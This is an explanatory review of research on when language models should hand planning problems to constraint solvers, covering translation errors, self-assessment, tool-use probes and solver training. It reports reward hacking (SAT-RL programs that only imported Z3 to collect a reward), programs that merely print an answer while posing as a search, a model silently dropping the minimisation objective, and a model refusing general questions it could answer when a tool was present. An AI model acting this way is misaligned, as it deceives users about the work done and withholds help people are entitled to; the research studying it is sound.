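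The choice between MiniZinc and Python with CP-SAT depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, switching from MiniZinc to Python adds about 17 correct answers and about 6 wrong ones per 100 instances. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The researchers examined the 12 problems behind most of the rejected answers from Python with CP-SAT, 750 cases in all, and traced every case to a mistranslation:

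- In 38% of cases, the model left out one or two of the stated rules, usually from a long description.
- In 36%, it guessed wrongly how to write the answer.
- In 16%, it replaced the problem with a more famous one. One problem asks for the cheapest trip to buy a list of goods, and the traveller may skip towns. Two models required a visit to every town, as in the travelling salesman problem.
- In 10%, it misread a special value. GPT-5.3-Codex took a fuel cost of 0 to mean that there was no road, when it meant that the road was free.

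Some of the wrongly written answers were arguably due to flaws in the benchmark. In a kidney-exchange problem, all three models listed an unmatched pair as exchanging with itself. The verifier rejected this, though the problem description had not ruled it out and a person would probably have understood it.

All three models failed on several of the same problems, which suggests that the descriptions of those problems were easy to misread. A second model asked to translate the same description may therefore make the same mistake, just as a second model shares errors with the first when it checks a plan.

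### Asking for a faster solver

Wang and colleagues also ran every test with a prompt that asked for efficiency and suggested standard techniques, such as tighter bounds and better search orders. The typical speed-up was only 3 to 12%, and many instances became slower. For the two stronger models, accuracy rose or fell by less than 4 percentage points. But with CP-SAT, DeepSeek-V3.2's correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were right fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

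The main danger is that the model adds a bound it has not proved. Suppose it adds the rule "no affordable plan brings more than 170 visitors" to speed up the organiser's search. The solver treats this like any other constraint, so it excludes the combination of B, C and E and again returns B, D and E as optimal. The earlier bound of 178.75 was safe because it was proved for every choice. A model may write "tight bound" in a comment without having such a proof.

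GPT-5.3-Codex made this mistake on the bus-driver problem, where the aim is to use as few shifts as possible. The input included a lower bound on the number of shifts. The model treated this bound as the answer, fixed the number of shifts to it in the program and removed the instruction to minimise. Accuracy fell from 75% to 8%, because in most instances the real minimum was higher and no roster could use so few shifts.

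When the model works in plain Python, it also writes the search itself, and the easiest way to make a search faster is to skip some of the possibilities. On a number-square puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex's first program tried every arrangement for small squares and used random swaps for larger ones. The version written for speed dropped the complete search and favoured swaps that looked promising. It often got stuck, and accuracy fell from 83% to 9%.

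The test procedure did little to discourage such changes. After each attempt, the software reported to the model whether the program ran, used the right format and finished in time, but not whether its answers were correct, so a program that quickly reached a wrong answer could pass. Developers who generate solvers automatically should expect the same problem if they test only speed and format.

Asking for speed can also help. On a chessboard problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a routine that found a valid knight's tour and passed it to CP-SAT. This raised accuracy from 7% to 57%. Voboril and Szeider's rewritten constraint models often led to better solutions. It seems reasonable to keep the plain constraint model and accept a faster one only if it gives the same optimal values on instances that both can solve.

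### Solving the problem before translating it

A reasoning model may work out the answer before it writes the program. For the organiser, it might try several combinations in its reasoning, settle on B, C and E, and then write code for CP-SAT. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,000 programs and the reasoning behind them from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. A separate language model labelled the reasoning and agreed with a human on 94% of the paragraphs they both labelled.

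In 85% of cases, the model did some of the solver's work in its reasoning by assigning, testing or ruling out values. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens and was mostly wasted, because the program usually searched for the answer again. Doing more or less of it had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning. Of these, 47 just printed the finished answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of them, all for the task of visiting friends. Another 88 fixed some of the decisions in advance, and 28 arranged the search to reach the answer already chosen.

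A program that only prints the answer the model already reached in its reasoning looks like a solver but lacks a solver's guarantee. When that earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 programs that printed it passed, so checking only the output doesn't show whether a program searched for its answer or just printed it.

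An independent search doesn't remove every shared error either. In 37 of those 84 cases, the program reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning, probably because both followed from the model's initial misreading of the problem.

The researchers tried two kinds of warning, which reduced the behaviour by about a quarter. The warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's printed answers, but some of its programs still visited friends in an order the model had chosen in its reasoning. Hiding the values from the model worked much better. The prompt replaced people and times with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points (interval −0.5 to 5.9). The researchers tested this with only two models and two datasets.

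### Letting users mark constraints as hard or soft

Sometimes the translation fails because the user didn't say how strict a condition was. "Finish by six" might refer to a legal closing time or just a hope. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a planning tool that has users type each constraint in ordinary language and mark it as hard or soft.

A language model translates each hard constraint into linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen, when and in what order. The tool then translates the result back into ordinary language, and the user can accept it or delete it and try again. GPT-4 then writes three plans, and another step translates each one into a form readable by a model checker, a program that examines every state a plan passes through and reports any broken rule. For soft constraints, a language model rates each plan from one to five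 stars and explains the rating.

The tool lists the plans with the fewest hard violations first, so a user may still see a plan that breaks a hard constraint. The organiser could mark the budget and volunteer hours as hard constraints and the welcoming atmosphere as a soft one. They should then ignore the stars of any plan that is over budget.

Twelve people tried the tool with both hard and soft constraints, with only one kind, and with neither. They rated the full version more useful and more satisfying than the version with neither, and they needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. They also found the version with only hard constraints less useful than the full one, partly because each check took about three minutes. Ratings for the full version and the version with only soft constraints did not differ significantly. Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant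 accountant, relied mostly on hard constraints for things like budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft ones blank.

These measures reflect what users thought, and the translations themselves were imperfect. On 36 rules from the study, the text of the translations was on average 83% similar to versions written by the researchers, which doesn't mean that 83% of the rules were right. Many differences were harmless changes of wording, but some changed the rule. For example, "At least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" became a rule that the cook gets a snack at some point, not necessarily during cooking. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 and a small Llama model, so current models would probably translate better.

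### Choosing a remedy

Asking the user to confirm the translation takes little effort, and only the user knows what the request meant. But this check works only if the user notices the mistake. Six of the twelve U-Define users were frustrated because the tool had misread a rule or missed a violation, even though they could review every translated rule. The study did not measure how many wrong translations they caught. A model that turns the formal version back into words may also hide the error, for example by describing "less than 1,000" as "a budget of 1,000 euros".

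A concrete case is easier to judge. The tool could ask, "Would a plan that costs exactly 1,000 euros be acceptable?" The organiser would say yes, which shows that "less than" is wrong. *Intent Formalization* (2026) similarly recommends turning what a user wants from a program into checks such as tests. The checks don't have to cover the whole request and can start with the parts people are most likely to misread.

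*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver and a language model to check whether a translation matches the user's request. For each constraint, the solver looks for a plan within the limit, one exactly at it and one beyond it. The model then decides from the original request whether each plan is allowed, and the translation loses points when the model disagrees with it. Other tests hide some values in the solver's best plan and ask the model to fill them in. The system scores up to ten translations and uses the one with the highest score.

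Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 62.5% to 72.8%. When a translation by GPT-4o passed every test, it was right 91.5% of the time, but only about a third of its correct translations passed every test. The method can also miss errors, because the model may misread the request in the same way when it translates and when it judges, and because tests that come from the translation can't cover a constraint the translation left out.

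Most of these tests would miss the organiser's slip. Suppose the translation sets the limit at 999 euros. No plan costs exactly that much. Only two plans exceed the limit and take no more than 10 hours: B, C and E for 1,000 euros, and B, C and D for 1,050. The solver still maximises visitors, so it returns B, C and D. The model correctly labels this plan too expensive, which agrees with the translation. Only the test that hides every value could catch the error, and only if the model found the plan for 175 visitors by itself. A test at 1,000 euros, the figure in the request, would catch it directly.

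Independently checking the plan against the organiser's own table would catch a plan that is over budget, but it can't show that a better one was available. Comparing the solver's plan with one from another source sometimes reveals a better one. If a model plans unaided, finds B, C and E, and the check accepts them, then the solver's "optimal" 165 must be wrong. Likewise, any valid plan disproves a report that none exists. The redundant solving that Amonkar and colleagues found could therefore be useful. In 1,174 cases, they could compare the answer in the reasoning with the output of a program that had searched independently. The two matched 1,027 times, and by the paper's counts only about 37 of the matching answers were wrong. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, since some problems have several valid answers, but it is a reason to look again and takes little work to detect.

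Hiding the values prevents the model from working out an answer in its reasoning, so this comparison is no longer possible. But it also rules out printed answers and many copying errors. If the program reads D's cost from the organiser's table when it runs, the model can't mistype it as 250. The same program also works next year with new prices. The method needs a request whose numbers are easy to separate from its rules, and the model can still get "less than" wrong, since it writes that condition itself.

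## Can a model tell in advance that it needs a solver?

Deciding for each request whether to use a solver only works if something can predict, before a plan exists, that the model would get it wrong. Many systems leave this prediction to the model. Predicting this takes three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

To decide whether it needs a solver, a model has to identify the hard constraints in the request, estimate its chance of meeting them unaided, and then call the solver if that chance is low or answer directly if it is high. An organiser who writes "we have 1,000 euros, and the volunteers can manage ten hours between them" has stated two constraints without calling them constraints. If the model overlooks the volunteer hours, its estimate will be for an easier problem than the real one. A better estimate would not help if the model estimates a low chance of success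 but writes a plan without the solver anyway.

Researchers have tested the first ability least. The best evidence comes from translation, where *Formalize, Don't Optimize* found that models often left out rules stated in the request. Researchers have tested the other two often, but mostly with calculators, search engines or programming tasks rather than solvers.

### Predicting success before trying

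*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, because a model that reasons first can solve the whole task before it gives an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, although the Claude models seemed to improve over time.

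Overconfidence matters less if a model still gives higher estimates to the tasks it can solve than to those it can't. Suppose a model estimates a 95% chance of success on tasks it always solves and 90% on tasks it always fails. The second estimate is far too high, but a user who knows the pattern can delegate every task with an estimate below 93%. No threshold would help if the model estimated 95% for every task. Researchers often measure this ability to sort tasks with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random task the model fails as riskier than a random task it solves. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

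In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Success paid $1, failure cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract on average, while accepting everything would earn nothing. After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them and making a profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious, but no better at predicting which tasks it could do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the bad decisions came from errors in those estimates. A model like this would underestimate its error rate when working alone, and so delegate too little.

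Starting the work did not reliably improve the estimates either. Ten models worked on 500 larger programming tasks and estimated their chances of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and reasoning models had no advantage.

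*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to delegation by having six open models choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger system. On the paper's scale, a model that always makes the same choice scores at most 0.5. Before any training, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics and between 0.42 and 0.46 on science. The two OLMo2 models scored 0.67 and 0.74 on mathematics.

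Letting the model try the question was more informative than using the question alone. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, none of the untrained methods that used only the question scored above 0.57. A method that looked for the least certain token in one written answer scored 0.76, and one that compared five answers scored 0.78. These results favour drafting a plan first and delegating to a solver if something looks wrong, at least when drafting takes little compute.

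The wording of the question may also matter. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to assess themselves in several ways on 38 tasks. Confidence was an inconsistent and overoptimistic guide. On tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, the model's estimate of effort predicted failure best. For a timetable, it may therefore be better to ask a model how much work the task will take than how sure it is.

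### Tool calls that don't follow need

A model that estimated well when it needs a tool, and acted on those estimates, would call tools mostly on questions it would get wrong without them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested this with mathematics problems and a Python tool. Each model first answered every question eight times without the tool. Questions it got right at least half the time counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex.

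On school-level problems, the models averaged 0.93 tool calls per simple question. Four models trained specifically to use tools raised this average, and the six models accessed through an API averaged 0.53. More worryingly, the number of calls depended little on difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro made 0.86 calls per simple question and 0.88 per complex one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made more calls per simple question (0.44) than per complex one (0.33).

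GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem: it called the tool too rarely. It averaged 0.10 calls on simple questions and 0.20 on complex ones, so it used the tool on at most one complex question in five. Its accuracy on complex questions rose only from 11% to 17%, whereas Gemini's rose from 12% to 63%. Part of any such gain is an artefact, because the researchers sorted the questions by the same eight attempts they used as the baseline. A model that failed some questions by bad luck would have done better on them on any second try.

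A finer test used 1,024 unaided attempts per question. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions that it solved alone more than 90% of the time. On questions that it solved alone less than 20% of the time, both it and Gemini 3 often made no calls.

A model can also fail both to call a tool and to answer the question itself. *When Tools Get in the Way* used 500 pairs of questions from ten subjects. In each pair, one question needed a tool, such as a weather lookup, and the other tested general knowledge of the same subject. Six models answered 98.2% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when the unnecessary tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide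 weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

The one-sentence fix, which told the models that tools were optional, raised Flash-Lite to 64.4% but cut GPT-OSS 20B's tool use on questions that needed the tool from 94.4% to 72.4%. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may not have the problem. It is still worth testing for, because an assistant with a solver might refuse to discuss whether an open day sounds welcoming.

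### Saying one thing and doing another

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement and action separately. Its benchmark has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 need outside tools, 398 need none and 368 mix the two. In one test, each of 18 models listed the tools it would need for each task, and in the other it did the tasks with tools available.

On tasks that needed tools, GPT-5.5 listed and used exactly the right ones in 86% of cases. In another 9%, it listed the right ones but did not use them correctly, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-R1. On tasks that supposedly needed no tools, GPT-5.5 correctly listed none 68% of the time but used none only 33% of the time. In 45% of these tasks, it listed none and then called one anyway.

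But the "no tool" label is doubtful. It depends on the kind of tool and is the same for every model, and the models that followed it most closely often did worse. GPT-5 used no tools on 59% of the tasks with this label and passed 61% of them, as judged by GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking used no tools on just 14% and passed 96%. If tool calls helped Claude pass, they should not count as overuse. The benchmark also favours GPT-5 because it kept only tasks on which GPT-5's tool use had matched the labels.

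Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring the first ability, noticing what a request requires. But only one of the six properties that made a tool necessary, complex computation, describes what a solver does. The others include live data and private records.

### When2Tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, introduce a benchmark called When2Tool, which bases need on each model's own results. It has 18 environments, each with its own type of task and tools, and each environment has three levels of difficulty. They cover three reasons for using a tool:

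- Calculation: 20 + 20 is easy, and multiplying numbers in the billions is hard.
- Knowledge: the capital of France is easy, and a fact about an invented organisation is hard.
- Step-by-step execution: predicting the output of a one-line program is easy, and tracing 20 rounds of a loop is hard.

Fifteen environments have single-step tasks, and the other three have tasks that chain three steps. The environments contain 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models and two Llama models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, the models solved on average 69% of the easy test tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

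When tools were available, the models often called them even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy single-step tasks, although it could solve about three-quarters of the easy tasks without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls, but many were probably justified because it could solve only 37% of the easy tasks without tools.

Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. The three smaller Qwen models lost between 16 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, each call saved per task lowered accuracy by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Qwen3-32B lost less than a point, and both Llama models improved slightly, so whether the instruction harms a product can depend on the model it uses. Asking for tools "only if necessary" changed very little.

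Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting helped Qwen3-14B. Under the "sparingly" prompt, it scored 85.5% with reasoning and 77.3% without, using about the same number of calls. But the Llama models almost completely stopped using tools when asked to reason first. They wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, and the smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

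### A probe on the model's internal state

As a model processes a question, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state (2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe is a small separate program that doesn't change the model.

Sun and colleagues took each model's hidden states from all layers at the last token before it began to answer. They had each model try 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary for the tasks it failed. Fitting a logistic regression to predict these labels from the hidden states took seconds.

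On the 2,250 single-step test tasks, the probes had an AUROC of between 0.89 and 0.96 and classified between 85% and 89% of tasks correctly. When they were trained on only 90 labelled tasks, their AUROC was still between 0.81 and 0.89.

### Probe and Prefill

The researchers then used the probe to steer the model, a method they call Probe and Prefill. If the probe's estimate is below a threshold, the software begins the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The extra step takes less than a millisecond.

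With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The "sparingly" prompt saved about as many calls but cost 8.4 points. The results for each model vary widely:

| Model | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy (%): default → Probe and Prefill | Tool calls: default → Probe and Prefill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2 → 88.3 | 2,709 → 2,128 |
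| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2 → 88.5 | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7 → 92.4 | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1 → 90.1 | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 79.5 → 69.7 | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 83.1 → 88.3 | 4,377 → 2,871 |

The average loss is small partly because Llama-3.3-70B gained five points. The other five models lost about three points on average, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten even though its probe was good. The Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence.

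A lower threshold is better when accuracy matters more than speed. At 0.3, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4%, better than its default, and still made 19% fewer calls.

Using the probe to choose Qwen3-4B's opening sentence also worked better than asking the model whether it could manage without tools. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy and asking the model gave 87.1%. When the researchers instead asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, the model gave the same score so often that three of the five thresholds produced identical results.

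### Do the models already know?

The paper's title says that models already know when to call tools. The probe supports a weaker claim, that the hidden state contains information that predicts failure. A trained probe can extract information that the model does not use.

That information may also be superficial. Hard When2Tool tasks tend to have huge numbers, invented names or long lists of meetings, and a probe could learn to recognise these without any information about the model's abilities. The AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks of the same difficulty level, which is some evidence against this. But each level mixes very different tasks, such as counting the squares on a chessboard and computing a cryptographic hash, so recognising the type of task could explain much of that result.

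Sun and colleagues also trained a probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With Qwen3-4B and a threshold of 0.7, using this probe gave 82.2% accuracy, while the original probe gave 84.8% with slightly fewer calls. Labels based on the model's own failures seem to help, but the gap is small, and the researchers say the comparison does not rule out that the probe relies on surface cues. A stronger test would compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the question.

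If the probe detects a general sense of "I can't do this", it should work on new kinds of task. The researchers trained it on three of the five single-step environments in each category and tested it on all five. It did about as well as before, but only two of the five were new, and large numbers are a sign of difficulty in most of the calculation tasks. In a harder test, they applied the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B, without retraining, to six sets of general-knowledge questions. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, better than guessing but far below 0.95.

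Other studies also found that probes do worse when difficulty is less visible. Yang and colleagues report that separate probes and adapters scored 0.62 to 0.73 on mathematics but only 0.51 to 0.56 on science, on the scale where always making the same choice scores at most 0.5. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signals for arithmetic than for factual questions, and suggests that the difficulty of a long expression is visible in a way that the difficulty of a factual question isn't.

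Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least one of ten unaided attempts. By this strict standard, four small models made the wrong decision about using a tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of factual ones. Llama-3.2-3B skipped the calculator on three-quarters of the arithmetic questions where it needed one. The probe often correctly detected whether a tool was needed even when the model acted wrongly, so the researchers conclude that most mistakes arise when the model turns this internal information into an action.

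Forcing or blocking tool calls according to the probe cut wrong decisions about whether to use a calculator on arithmetic questions from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen3-8B result is less impressive than it looks, because the model needed the calculator on only about 14% of the questions and never calling it would have been wrong only that often. For Llama, never calling it would have been wrong about 41% of the time, so the probe helped a great deal.

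Editing the hidden state directly is riskier. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied models that could answer, call a tool, ask for missing details or decline. One edit to Phi-3.5-mini's hidden states corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 already correct decisions it acted on. They also found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably predict where an edit would work.

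These results support using a probe as a predictor that takes little compute for familiar types of task, but they don't show that the models are generally aware of their limits.

### How close these tasks come to planning

The When2Tool environment closest to planning is meeting scheduling. An easy task is to decide whether there is a free hour between two meetings, and a hard one is to find the first free hour among 15 meetings. This is a constrained search, but each meeting can be checked separately, and the tool finds the free slot directly. The model doesn't have to formalize anything or balance one constraint against another.

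In the organiser's problem, the difficulty depends on how the limits interact. Choosing the most popular activity first gives A and B whether the budget is 900 or 1,000 euros. That pair is the best choice at 900 euros, but falls 15 visitors short of the best at 1,000. A model can't tell which request is harder from the number of activities or the size of the figures. This may be why a score based only on a problem's structure worked poorly in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*.

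A probe trained on planning requests might still do better than one trained on arithmetic. In When2Tool, 90 labelled tasks were enough to train a useful probe, so a company that schedules deliveries could run its model on a few hundred past requests and label each plan with a verifier. It should also run the same requests with the solver, to check that the model uses it well. Wu and colleagues' classifier sent Mistral Small to a calculator that the model used badly. The company would need an open model or the developer's help, because a probe requires access to hidden states.

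There is even less evidence on the strongest current models. They usually reason before they act, so they can start on a plan, find that it is getting difficult and then call a solver. None of the probe results above covers this behavior, and Barkan and colleagues' experiment with longer tasks is a reason not to assume that models do it well.

### Which mistake costs more

If a model doesn't call a solver when it needs one, the organiser can end up with a confidently worded plan that breaks the budget. An unnecessary call usually takes only a few minutes and some computing. If an undetected mistake costs 500 euros and a solver call costs 10, one mistake costs as much as 50 unnecessary calls. The model should therefore call the solver when it's unclear whether one is needed, and a probe that guides this decision should have a low threshold for making the call.

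The main exception is a model that translates so badly that it makes more mistakes with a solver than without one.

Failing to call a solver when one is needed is much less dangerous if a program checks every plan and the model calls the solver whenever a plan fails. The check won't catch an affordable plan, such as A and B, that falls short of the best one, but the wording of the request is a useful clue. When someone asks for the most visitors or the cheapest route, or asks whether any plan is possible, and there are too many choices to list, the model can call a solver without first judging its own ability.

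## Can the decision to delegate be trained?

The probe that Sun and colleagues built steered models towards or away from a tool without changing the models themselves. Training does change the model, and can teach it two skills. The first is using a solver well, which means translating the request correctly, running the solver and reading the result. This skill lowers q, the delegation rule's term for the error rate with the solver. The second is knowing when to use a solver, which depends on the gap between q and p, the model's error rate when it works alone. Researchers have made clear progress on the first skill with constraint problems, but have mostly studied the second with mathematics and web search.

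### Teaching a model to use a solver

*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to use solvers on logic puzzles. The models first learned to reproduce 1,260 examples, each pairing a problem with a correct solver program. The examples cover five software packages, including Z3 and OR-Tools, and 16 kinds of problem, nine of them from Karp's list of NP-complete problems.

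The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model tries each puzzle several times, a program scores every attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The 1,575 training puzzles came from SAT-Bench, whose creators generated logical formulas and had a language model turn each rule into a sentence. Every puzzle asks whether all the rules can hold at once, so the answer is yes or no. The score for an attempt is the sum of four rewards:

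- Format: 0.1 for an answer in the required format.
- Correctness: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer.
- Running call: 0.1 if the last program runs without compilation errors and uses the required solver.
- Equivalence: 1 if the program's constraints are logically equivalent to the formula behind the puzzle.

Z3 tests whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a combination of true and false values that satisfies one but not the other. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they are written differently. In one example, the model left out one of four rules and still received the full reward, because the other three implied the missing one.

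The organiser's limit on hours is redundant in the same way. Every choice that costs at most 1,000 euros takes at most 10 hours, so a program without that limit would pass the test, but one that required the cost to be "less than 1,000 euros" would fail because it excludes B, C and E. The equivalence reward therefore penalises mistranslations that a check on the finished plan can miss. However, the reward needs a reference formula, which an ordinary request doesn't have. It also compares only constraints, so a request for the best plan would need a separate check on the objective.

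### What the training achieved

Sun and Meel compared their method with ReTool, a 2025 method that trains models to combine written reasoning with code. Their version of ReTool rewarded the model for format, correct answers and running code, but not for using a solver or translating faithfully. The table shows the percentage of 525 unseen SAT-Bench puzzles that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Untrained | ReTool baseline | SAT-RL, worked examples only | SAT-RL, both stages |
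| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.8 | 69.1 | 43.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.1 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 97.2 |

The larger model finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (93.0%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (92.0%). But it learned less about logic than its rise from 14.1% suggests. Before training, fewer than 20% of its responses contained an answer in a readable format, so more than 70% of the readable answers must have been right. The 14-point lead over ReTool is better evidence that the solver training helped.

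The researchers then tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,901 puzzles from another collection, Enigmata. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% for the ReTool baseline. About 180 of these puzzles are Sudokus or magic squares, which also appear in the worked examples, but they could account for at most 9.5 of the 26 points gained. On puzzles that need a sequence of moves, such as sliding tiles into order, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 46.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored much higher overall, at 72.5%.

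The worked examples mattered most. Without them, accuracy on SAT-Bench was 54.9%, about the same as guessing. The prompt also required the model to use one of the five solver packages, chosen at random. When the researchers removed this requirement, the model used Z3 for more than 99% of its calls. SAT-Bench accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on Enigmata fell to 52.7%.

Removing the equivalence reward led the model to exploit the 0.1 reward for programs that use the required solver and run without errors. Some of its programs only imported Z3 and printed a message saying so, which earned the reward without solving anything. Accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of solver calls with constraints equivalent to the true formula fell from 94.0% under the full reward to 80.6%. Accuracy fell less than equivalence because a wrong translation can still give the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

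### When answering pays

The correctness reward also teaches the model when to admit that it doesn't know. Suppose it is right with probability x, and a wrong answer scores −(1 + ε), where ε is a small extra penalty. Answering then earns x − (1 − x)(1 + ε) on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

x > (1 + ε) / (2 + ε).

This threshold is slightly above 50%, or 52.4% if ε were 0.1. It discourages random guessing on yes-or-no puzzles, but someone with a fixed budget would probably want far more certainty. To make answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be 9, because at 90% confidence the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9).

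This reward concerns whether to answer, and SAT-RL does not teach a model when to do without a solver. Every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage requires the model to use one. The rewards would favour a solver even without that instruction, because a correct answer reached by reasoning alone earns 1.1, while a correct translation followed by "I don't know" earns 1.2.

### Training examples for the decision

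The idea of training models on tool calls that helped them goes back to Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, such as a calculator call before a total. The researchers ran each call and kept it only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the following words when it can see the call and its result. L⁻ is the same measure without the result, and τ is a threshold. The model then trained on the text with the remaining calls. This filtering criterion resembles the utility that Wu and colleagues later measured, although making text easier to predict is not the same as making an answer correct.

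*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) provides a benchmark and a training set for deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing details or admit that the available tools can't help. Each question comes with several possible responses, so the researchers could train models to prefer the right one to a wrong one, which worked considerably better than ordinary fine-tuning. Such training would help when an organiser forgets to mention the volunteer hours, since the model should ask about them before calling a solver. It is less useful for deciding whether a complete request is easy enough for the model to handle alone.

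That is closer to the aim of Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, who fine-tuned models to use tools only for what they didn't already know. Their trained models were more confident at the steps where they chose correctly between reasoning and calling a tool. Qian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o called tools too rarely in the part of the test about users' intentions, where it lost more accuracy than their trained 7-billion-parameter model.

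Another 2025 study, by a different team led by an author named Xu, also fine-tuned models to skip unnecessary calls. Sun and colleagues point out that its tools returned the correct answer, so q is close to zero and the training includes no requests where using the tool makes the answer worse. A model trained this way could learn when it needs help, but not when its own mistranslations would make a solver unhelpful.

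*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* trained ReTool-32B on pairs of correct answers to the same school mathematics problem, one with few or no tool calls and one with many. On a standard test, the model's average fell from 2.5 calls per question to 0.5, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. But pairs like these always favour fewer calls, and they include no answers that were wrong because the model failed to call a tool.

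### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning can train the decision to delegate without examples of the right choice, but the results depend heavily on the reward. When *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for correct answers, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem during training. This reward has no penalty for calls, so c in the delegation rule is zero and even a tiny improvement makes a call worthwhile. It also does nothing to discourage calls that change nothing.

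More tool calls can be the right result of training. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both a model's accuracy and its average number of executable calls on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The average rose from under one call per attempt to about one. The reward for correct answers works well when a tool is usually needed, but it gives a model little reason to learn when it doesn't need one.

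### How a penalty can teach under-delegation

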